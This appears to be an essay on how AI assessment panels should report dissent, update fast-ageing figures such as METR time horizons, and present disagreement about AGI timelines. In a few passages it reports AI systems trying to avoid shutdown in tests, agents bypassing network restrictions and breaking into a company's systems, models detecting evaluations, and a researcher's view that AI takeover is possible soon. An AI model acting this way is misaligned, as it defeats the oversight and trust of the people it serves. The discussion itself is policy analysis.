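Some philosophers argue that dissent can strengthen a report. As Hulme summarises them, Beatty and Moore warn that requiring consensus tempts a group to declare agreement too early to protect its authority, which they think depends on the integrity of the process. Rescher argues that publishing credible minority opinions can increase the authority of science by showing that the panel gave a fair hearing to everyone with relevant expertise. If members are free to dissent in print and none disputes a finding, their agreement also means more than it would under a rule that forced them to agree.

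Hulme also describes an argument from courts and parliaments, which make authoritative decisions by majority. This comparison is weaker because a court's judgement binds people even if it doesn't persuade them. A scientific panel can only persuade, so a minister can legally ignore a finding that passed by 21 votes to 19.

Which side is right probably depends on what readers already believe. People who follow AI know that prominent researchers disagree in public, so a report that showed them agreeing on everything would look evasive. On a settled question, the greater danger is that one dissenter out of 40 gets half the attention. Stating the size and expertise of each group should help in both situations.

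None of these arguments about how readers ought to react rests on a test with ministers or their advisers. The experiments on trust described earlier used ranges from a single source, so they don't settle the question either. The Iraq estimate did reach legislators, but the evidence from it on the effect of dissent is mostly one senator's account of his own vote. O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that choosing between a full range and no figure would require many more cases and a close study of how policymakers use assessments.

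An AI panel could gather some of this evidence itself. Before its next report, it could send one disputed finding to a few dozen ministerial advisers. Half would see only the majority's sentence, and the rest would also see a short minority statement after it. The panel could then ask each adviser to write the two lines they would show their minister.

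## Keeping findings current when they date within months

A finding that experts agree on and word clearly can still mislead a minister who reads it a year later. Every panel has an evidence cut-off, the date after which it considers no new research for the report. A finding's age is the time since that date, so findings are already weeks or months old when the report is published. This hardly matters on many subjects, but in AI some of the most quoted figures double several times a year.

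### How quickly a printed figure falls behind

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months the printed figure is too low by this factor:

2^(m/d)

The best-known quantity of this kind is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every seven months over the long run since 2019.

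Suppose a panel stops reading new research two months before publication, and its report then circulates for a year. By the end, the evidence is 14 months old. At the faster rate, time horizons double 3.9 times in 14 months, so a time horizon printed in the report is too low by a factor of about 15.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (publication day, after a two-month lag) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
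| 4 months (one-month lag, three months in circulation) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 14 months (two-month lag, 12 months in circulation) | 15 | 4 |

At the faster rate, every extra month multiplies the gap by 1.2, whether it falls before or after publication. But an annual report has far more months to save after publication. Cutting the two-month lag to one month would lower the factor from 15 to 12, while replacing the figure after three months instead of 12 would lower it to 2.6. (The 18 weeks that the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary took to get from complete draft to approved text would more than double the gap by themselves.)

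A panel can also decide how much error it will accept and work out from that when to replace a figure. If the figure may be wrong by a factor of two at most, the panel has to replace it by the time the evidence is one doubling time old. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a one-month lag between collecting the evidence and publishing the figure, the figure can circulate for about 11 weeks.

The formula works well for deciding when to recheck a figure, but poorly for calculating the new one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured by late 2025 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A year of growth at the faster rate would have raised that to about 50 hours, but METR's highest figure in November 2026 was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

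A miss of that size is unsurprising, given how rough the measurements are. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Over a few months, the noise can easily be larger than the real change, so a panel that updated the number every month would be showing its readers mostly noise.

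The rate of growth seems to be a more reliable figure to print than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would still change the factor of 15 to 12 or 20.

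METR's doubling time also describes only the kind of task METR tests. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that other work may not have seen the same acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. An AI panel should therefore not apply the 3.6-month doubling time to its chapters on schools or hospitals.

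A time horizon 15 times as long does not mean that a model is 15 times as capable. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and concluded that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. How much a figure's age matters depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether AI agents need supervision may reach the same answer with a badly outdated figure, but one setting a threshold at a week's work needs a current figure.

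### Which claims dated and which held

The AI reports published since January 2025 give some idea of how long their main claims last.

| Report | Claim | Later development | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report, January 2025 | How well the best models did on hard tests | OpenAI announced much better results for its model o3 | Before publication |
| Safety report, February 2026 | AI agents reached the top 5 per cent in cybersecurity competitions | AI agents broke into a real company's systems | About five months |
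| UN report, July 2026 | Task length doubles every four to seven months | METR's estimate fell to 3.6 months | Under five months |
| UN report, July 2026 | AI systems broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings" | The UN panel described agents breaking restrictions in real systems | 12 weeks |

The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, was finished on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced the first results for o3, and Yoshua Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that they were significantly stronger than those of any earlier model. The report was therefore already out of date on one of its central subjects when it was published. Adding a one-page note was the right response.

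The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, included the result about cybersecurity competitions. An official who knew only that result would not have expected the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, though the break-in did not disprove it, since a competition and a real attack are not on the same scale. The edition also highlighted gold-medal performance in mathematics, which remains true as history but stopped describing the best systems once AI began proving famous open problems later that year.

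Small differences in a doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. METR's later figure of 3.6 months is only just outside the UN panel's range, but over 14 months it implies growth by a factor of 15, compared with the panel's 4 to 11. A minister who took the middle of the panel's range of doubling times would expect less than half the growth that METR's figure implies.

The phrase about laboratories went out of date in a different way. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that evidence of AI agents violating instructions was accumulating, and its executive summary gave the example of laboratory tests in which AI systems tried to avoid being shut down. Agents at OpenAI had been bypassing network restrictions since May, as the panel later explained on its web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel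 could hardly have included this incident, which was still unfolding on the day it published. Its sentence was accurate, but by September readers could easily have taken the word "laboratory" to mean that agents had violated instructions only in tests.

Several broader claims have held up. The February and July reports both warned that safeguards lag behind AI's capabilities, and the UN panel repeated this in September. Both reports also described models that can detect when someone is testing them. The February figure of "at least 700 million" weekly users is still correct because a minimum stays true as the number grows, though it becomes less informative each month.

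Some of these claims survived partly because they are vague. "Safeguards are falling behind" contains no number or date that could prove wrong. A panel could make the claim more useful by naming the evidence that would change its mind, such as a year in which outside testers failed to get past the safeguards of any leading model.

### Shorter reports between the annual ones

In 2025, the International AI Safety Report team began publishing short Key Updates, each on part of the subject, because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report to capture (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). *First key update* (International AI Safety Report, 2025) appeared on 15 October and covered capabilities and the risks that come with them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and covered safeguards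 and risk management.

The updates contained news that policymakers could use. The number of companies with a published framework for managing risks from advanced AI more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, so a regulator relying on a January count would have missed more than half of them. Three leading developers had also strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

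The updates would have helped readers more if they had been spaced evenly through the year, rather than two of them appearing six weeks apart. When the first update appeared, the evidence in the January report was more than ten months old, so even with a seven-month doubling time its figures for task length would have been nearly three times too low. Readers then received two updates and a new full edition within 16 weeks. There seems to have been no Key Update since that edition, which was ten months old by early December 2026.

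The date of the full edition depends partly on the diplomatic calendar. The International AI Safety Report (2026) press release for the February edition said the findings would inform a summit in India later that month. Governments are more likely to read a report just before they meet, which is a good reason to keep a fixed annual date. Updates don't have to follow the diplomatic calendar, so they can respond to events.

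The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. This should help the brief last, because the facts of the incident will stay the same even if later models show that the panel was wrong about where it may lead.

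The choice of subject is more conspicuous in a brief about one event than in an annual report. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case and how the panel framed it. They think the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the AI. The criticism is only partly fair, since the press release calls neglected cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson", though it then calls the agents' goals the graver concern. Publishing a rule beforehand would make the choice of subject easier to defend, as with the choice of findings for a summary.

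### What a living assessment involves

A living assessment is revised whenever important new evidence appears, rather than only occasionally. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers keep a living review current by searching for new studies on a fixed schedule, often every month, and rewriting the conclusion when a study would change it. Guideline panels worked in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic because new trial results on possible treatments kept appearing.

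The method suits questions that matter to a pending decision, where the current answer is uncertain and researchers are likely to produce better evidence soon. The team can stop when any of these conditions no longer applies. Stopping saves substantial work, because someone has to search for and judge new studies even in months when the conclusion stays the same.

Living assessments are more necessary in AI than in medicine, and more difficult. A drug's effect on the body mostly stays the same, so each new trial adds to the old ones and the estimate gets more precise. A new AI model can make old results irrelevant to what governments face today. Authors then have to replace the old evidence instead of adding to it, and the latest answer may rest on a single test. Medical reviewers can also look up registered trials to see what is coming, but AI companies often release models with little warning.

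The closest thing to a living assessment in AI is probably METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results with a dated list of changes. The list has 17 entries between March 2025 and May 2026, most of which add new models. Evaluating a model typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks to find the setup in which it performs best. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total, and several people check the runs for cheating.

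Even this page falls behind. In August 2026, the newest entry in its list was from 8 May, and METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. Further down the page, METR tells readers not to treat it as a complete record, but a minister's adviser who sees the words "most up-to-date measurements" may not read that far.

The page also shows when to stop adding results. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks. Adding more models to the chart would have given readers newer numbers that meant very little. METR needed new tasks to measure the best models precisely, and it used harder ones for its November results.

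An AI panel could borrow the idea of a trigger for updates from medicine. It might promise to revise a finding within a month if a printed figure is off by more than a factor of two, if the source of a figure corrects it, or if an event makes a qualification such as "in laboratory settings" misleading. Everything else could wait for the next annual edition. The panel would have to check the triggers regularly, but doing so for a few dozen important findings would take much less work than rewriting the report.

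### Separating durable findings from perishable figures

Most findings in a report don't need continual updating, and a panel can work out which ones do by asking what would have to happen for each to become false. The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, contains examples of both kinds. It states that several layers of safeguards protect better than one because a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses. This follows from how the layers work, so it will probably still be true in five years. The update also reports that attackers given ten attempts get past a model's safeguards about half the time, a figure that could change with the next round of models.

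Statements about what AI cannot yet do are especially likely to go out of date, since one new model can disprove them. Counts, rankings and records also go out of date quickly. Descriptions of past events and explanations of why something happens usually last longer. A panel can put these longer-lasting findings in the main text and the figures likely to change in a dated online table, so that an editor can update a number without revising the chapter.

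The main text still needs some numbers, because "AI agents can do longer and longer tasks" gives a minister almost nothing to work with. Each number then needs its own date, since the date on the cover only shows when the report came out. A panel could write, for example:

> In November 2026, the best public AI models had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. That task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so this figure will probably be out of date after March 2027.

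The March date is one doubling time after METR published the figure. The date stays with the sentence when an adviser copies it, as a probability in brackets does, though no trial seems to have tested whether readers pay attention to such expiry dates.

The words "about an even chance" also matter because they give the success rate. METR publishes separate time horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success, and a model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If an editor replaced an old edition's 80 per cent figure with a new 50 per cent figure, readers would see progress that had not happened. An update has to match the success rate and the kind of task as well as the name of the measure.

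Dates are easy to get wrong when authors are in a hurry. A caption in the Second Key Update gives July 2025 as the latest release date for models in a chart of attacks, but the chart includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The mistake makes the evidence look older than it is, and a reader who relied on the caption might look elsewhere for newer results that the chart already contains.

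### Showing readers what changed

A number can change because AI improved, because researchers measured it differently or because someone made a mistake. Readers need to know which, since only the first reflects a change in AI. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although none of these models had changed. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That revision alone would raise the ageing factor over 14 months from 6 to almost 10.

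Five weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less. A panel that had printed the January figures would have needed to revise them, even though only the analysis had changed. METR listed the correction with a date on its results page, which is good practice. An assessment for ministers should also show the old and new figures and whether the change affects any of its conclusions.

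The panel also needs to update every copy of a revised number. In August 2026, even the FAQ on METR's own results page still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, the original estimate from before the January revision. In a 200-page report with three layers of summary, the same number may appear in half a dozen places, so the panel needs a list of where each important figure occurs.

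The UN panel posts each new version of its thematic brief at the same link and lists the earlier ones below, so an official can always find the latest text and still check what the panel wrote before. In July, the panel also promised to update its main report progressively through the year. The most useful first update to that report would be a note beside the sentence about laboratories, directing readers to the September brief.

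### What frequent updates cost

Faster publication leaves less time for checking. The Second Key Update lists 13 writers besides the chair, fewer than half the number listed in the full edition that followed. Government nominees commented on it, as they do on the full report, but the acknowledgements thank only three other people by name for their comments. The UN panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release repeats almost the same sentence within one quotation. The repetition was harmless, but a wrong number could get through the same way.

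The amount of review should depend on the change. Two people can replace a number in a table and have a third check it against the source. A change to a headline finding should go back to the whole panel, because it may reopen a disagreement that the members struggled to settle. If the panel publishes this rule beforehand, it will be harder for anyone to quietly rewrite a conclusion and call it a routine update.

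Author fatigue is harder to measure. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the Second Key Update, finished it ten weeks before the next full edition, which Clare also helped to lead. This overlap may be one reason no further Key Updates seem to have followed, although the team has not explained why. Scientists who join a panel for one report a year have not agreed to be on call every month. A living assessment therefore needs some paid staff to monitor the evidence and prepare changes, so that the scientists judge only the changes that matter.

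Frequent updates can also leave readers unsure which version is current. An Australian government page about the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, gives its publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early. The same site's copy of the report's *Second key update* (2025) is labelled "Date updated: 1 June 2026". A reader could reasonably think the evidence was from that June, although the text was by then more than six months old. The panel can't control other sites, but it can print the evidence cut-off date at the top of every summary.

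Officials also need the wording to stay the same while they act on it. A department may take months to turn a finding into a rule, and a minister who quotes a sentence in parliament does not want to find that it has changed. If the text kept changing, opponents of the rule could also argue for waiting until the next update. The annual edition should therefore stay fixed, with its own version number, and later changes should appear as dated notes beside the original text.

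## How to report deep disagreement about AI timelines

Nobody can measure when AI will be able to do most office work, and experts' estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of capability (their "AI timelines") now range from next year to well past 2050. Neither international AI report gives a date for such systems, which leaves ministers to get their dates from company executives and headlines. A panel could instead report how likely its members think it is that AI will reach a clearly defined milestone within a few years, show how their answers vary, and identify the questions that cause the disagreement.

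### How far apart the forecasts are

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

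The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

These numbers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), but someone who sees "2050" will probably think the experts consider AGI more likely than not by then. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough, because the medians of two separate questions don't strictly multiply. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who introduced the panel, found that each kind of uncertainty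 accounts for roughly half of the variation in its forecasts, so a range based on only one of them leaves out a lot.

Six months later, another group published much earlier dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a 2027 arrival somewhat less likely than not, but reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months.

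| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
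| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Under 50% chance in 2027 |

Most of the gap doesn't come from the different milestones. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder to build than the institute's AGI. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while the institute's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The institute's experts answered before METR's estimate came out, so some may have changed their forecasts since.

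Other researchers doubt the current approach to building AGI. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (reported in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). François Chollet, who created a well-known test of AI reasoning, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Both views predate the advances of 2026. They also don't imply a date for AGI, because a researcher can believe that AGI needs new methods and still expect someone to find them soon.

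### How earlier forecasts turned out

For half a century, researchers have asked experts when machines will match human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published 2016) describes a 1970s poll in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. At a 2011 conference, 35 participants gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave 2050, but they were different people using a different definition.

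Answers also depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, covers a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 (2060 in the previous year's survey) for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was almost 70 years later. The gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. If a panel gave ministers only one of these two dates, that date would mostly reflect which question the panel had asked.

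Researchers have also expected slower progress than occurred on questions that have since been settled. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

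The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel had the same trouble with a much shorter-term question. At the start of the 2026 survey, the best AI model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd found that superforecasters predicted the slowest progress of the groups with any expertise, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although the scoring includes Todd's own misses. Most of the scored questions concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where results come quickly. Forecasters who expected little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now were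 right. An expert who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may therefore still be right that AI will take decades to transform most work.

### Why an average date misleads

Suppose a panel has ten members, of whom five expect AGI in 2028 and five expect it in 2055. The mean is:

(5 × 2028 + 5 × 2055) ÷ 10 = 2041.5

None of the ten expects AGI in 2041 or 2042. The median doesn't help, because it is also 2041.5, the midpoint between the middle two answers. It is unstable too. If one member switches from 2055 to 2028, the mean falls to 2038.8 but the median falls to 2028. Newspapers could then report that experts had brought their AGI forecast forward by more than 13 years, when only one person had changed their mind.

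A government that plans for 2041 might start preparing seriously in the mid-2030s. That would be years too late if the first group is right. If the second group is right, it might be two decades too early, and officials would be writing rules for technology that will be quite different by the time it matters.

Averaging probabilities is less misleading than averaging dates. The panel could ask each member how likely AGI is by the end of 2030. If the first five say 60 per cent and the others say 4 per cent, the average is 32 per cent. Nobody holds that view either, so the panel should still show both groups' estimates. But a minister told there is a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2030 will take the near-term risk seriously, while a minister told "2041" won't know about that risk.

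It is unclear whether real experts fall into two camps this neatly. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 50 per cent of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expect 10 per cent. Either two separate groups or a smooth spread of opinion could produce this gap, and a panel has to look at the individual answers to tell which did.

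### Printing a range or every estimate

A panel's simplest option is to print one range that everyone accepts, such as "between 2028 and 2055". A minister can learn from it that neither "soon" nor "decades away" is a safe assumption. But most readers will take the middle of the range as the best guess. A range can also leave out a whole group's view. If a panel adopted the institute's figures of 2039 to 2065, the report would omit the view of people who expect AGI before 2030.

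Printing every member's estimate as a dot on a chart solves both problems. Readers can see whether there are two clusters or one wide spread, and can choose policies that make sense for both ends. But they may count the dots as votes. The UN General Assembly chose the 40 members of its panel partly by nationality and field, so 25 dots before 2035 would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. As with minority statements, it helps to know what each group specialises in. Dots also don't show how unsure each member is, so a panel can draw a line through each dot to show that member's range.

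The panel must also describe the question accurately. An early summary of the institute's results, which Wladawsky-Berger repeats, said that the average expert gave a "rapid" AI scenario a 23 per cent chance by 2030. The institute had asked experts to predict what share of its panel would pick that scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. An expert could expect 23 per cent of the panel to pick it and still think it had almost no chance of happening. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, but the wrong version was already circulating.

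### Scenarios without probabilities

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD to describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it makes too many mistakes to work without a lot of help. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on its own. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

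A ministry can test a plan against each scenario to see whether it works in only one, without knowing how likely each scenario is. For example, a ten-year programme to retrain office workers as programmers might work well if AI progress stalls, but would waste money if it accelerates.

It does need them to decide how much to spend on the other three. Without guidance, many readers will treat the four scenarios as equally likely or choose the one they find most comfortable. Some scenarios have also held up better than others. METR's November time horizon of 27 hours makes the scenario in which progress stalls look rather slow, at least in programming, but an official who opens the report now may still give that scenario a quarter of the weight.

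Climate scientists had a similar dispute 25 years ago. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios for future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. It used them in its 2001 assessment to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge the danger without probabilities, and that if the experts didn't supply them, less qualified people would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make. They argued that no experiment or historical record can establish the odds of those choices, so experts' numbers would look more scientific than they were.

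Both arguments apply to AI. Governments and companies can still decide to slow down, which is why Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on nobody doing so. A panel can do the same by stating what it assumes about policy. Schneider's argument seems stronger over short periods, because companies have already committed much of the money and equipment that will determine what AI can do in two years. For 2060, Grübler and Nakicenovic are probably right that a precise probability would mean very little.

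Readers can also mistake a scenario for a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI surpasses humans during 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Few people who see a year in a title will realise that the most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 85 per cent chance that it won't happen then.

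The scenario's detail made it easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The four scenarios in the safety report contain far fewer numbers, so readers in 2028 will have more trouble telling which one matches events.

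In 2021, the IPCC reported both a likely range for sea-level rise and a more extreme scenario. Under very high emissions, the likely range was 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. The IPCC separately described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which the rise approached two metres, which it could not rule out because scientists understand the ice sheets so poorly. This improved on the 2007 summary, whose main range left out rapid changes in the ice. A town planning a seafront car park can use the likely range, while engineers designing a coastal nuclear power station can prepare for two metres.

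An AI panel could likewise describe very early AGI as a separate outcome with its own consequences, but it should not copy the label "low-likelihood". Climate scientists broadly agreed that a two-metre rise in sea level was unlikely, whereas AI experts disagree about how likely very early AGI is. If a panel applied the label to AGI by 2028, it would be siding with the members who expect AGI in 2055.

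### Signs to watch and questions that divide experts

Members who disagree about dates may still agree on what would change their minds. An if-then statement pairs an observable sign with what the panel would conclude from it. In a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Bengio and colleagues report that AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

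The experts' estimate would presumably have risen too, so a gap might remain. But the superforecasters clearly thought that performance on month-long projects was important evidence. A panel could therefore tell ministers to watch for success on such projects, and governments could decide in advance how to respond, without first settling who is right about 2028. The panel would stay within the convention against prescribing policy as long as it said only how that success would change its forecast and left the response to governments.

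The weakness of this format is that the sign may come too late. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They then inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's estimate, and all of them moved their forecasts to 2027. A government that needs two years to pass a law could not wait for a sign like that. The evidence also came from inside one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

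The panel also has to write down what it would conclude from an outcome before that outcome is known. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent. When OpenAI published such a solution the following year, nobody had agreed on what it would imply for other kinds of work, so each side could decide for itself how much it mattered.

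A list of dividing questions goes further into the reasons. The following four draw mainly on the disagreements that Bengio and colleagues describe.

| Question | Answer that points to fast change | Answer that points to slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI speed up its own development? | Each advance helps to produce the next one sooner | Large experiments still take a long time, whoever designs them |
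| Will skills in mathematics and programming carry over to other work? | Similar training works for law, management and science | Progress stays fastest where a computer can check the answer |
| Will money, energy and data keep up? | Investment continues and shortages prove manageable | Poor returns or shortages slow the growth of computing power |
| Will organisations adopt AI quickly? | Firms copy competitors that gain from it | Approval, training and reorganisation take years |

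Officials can use such a list to decide which research to fund and which news to take seriously. It also shows that different ministries need different answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) is a good example. It examines what economists expect AI to do to the American economy and why, and also surveys AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters.

According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the vast majority of the disagreement in that study was between experts who assumed the same pace of AI progress but expected different economic effects. The median economist expected productivity growth of about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, rising to 1.9 or 2.0 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. The panel's main text describes these figures as AI's contribution to productivity, but its footnote describes them as total productivity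 growth. A finance minister might therefore learn more from the question about adoption than from any date for AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has designed a survey along these lines. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a round of questions about whether AI will accelerate AI research, included because some experts expect that acceleration to cause an explosion in capabilities.

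Listing the unresolved questions behind a disagreement has limits too. Learning that the answer depends on four things nobody knows does not help a minister who has to decide this year. Members may also have chosen a date by instinct and found the reasons afterwards, in which case settling a question would not bring their dates closer together.

### The evidence dilemma and the missing dates

Both AI reports describe the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues say that governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more weight on the second danger, warning that it might be too late to act by the time the evidence exists.

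The dilemma is worse if AGI comes sooner. Suppose it takes three years to find out whether a safety rule works and two more to pass it. A government that starts at the end of 2026 will have the rule in force at the end of 2031. If AGI comes in 2055, the government can wait for good evidence and still have the rule in force more than 20 years earlier. If AGI comes in 2028, a government that waits won't have the rule when it matters most. A report that explains the dilemma without giving the timelines leaves out the main information a minister needs to choose.

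The safety report does give forecasts with specific dates for some narrower questions. For instance, experts gave even odds that AI would score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The forecast was badly wrong but still useful, because an official who remembered it would know that AI had progressed much faster than the experts expected. An official could not learn this from a statement that progress might slow or accelerate.

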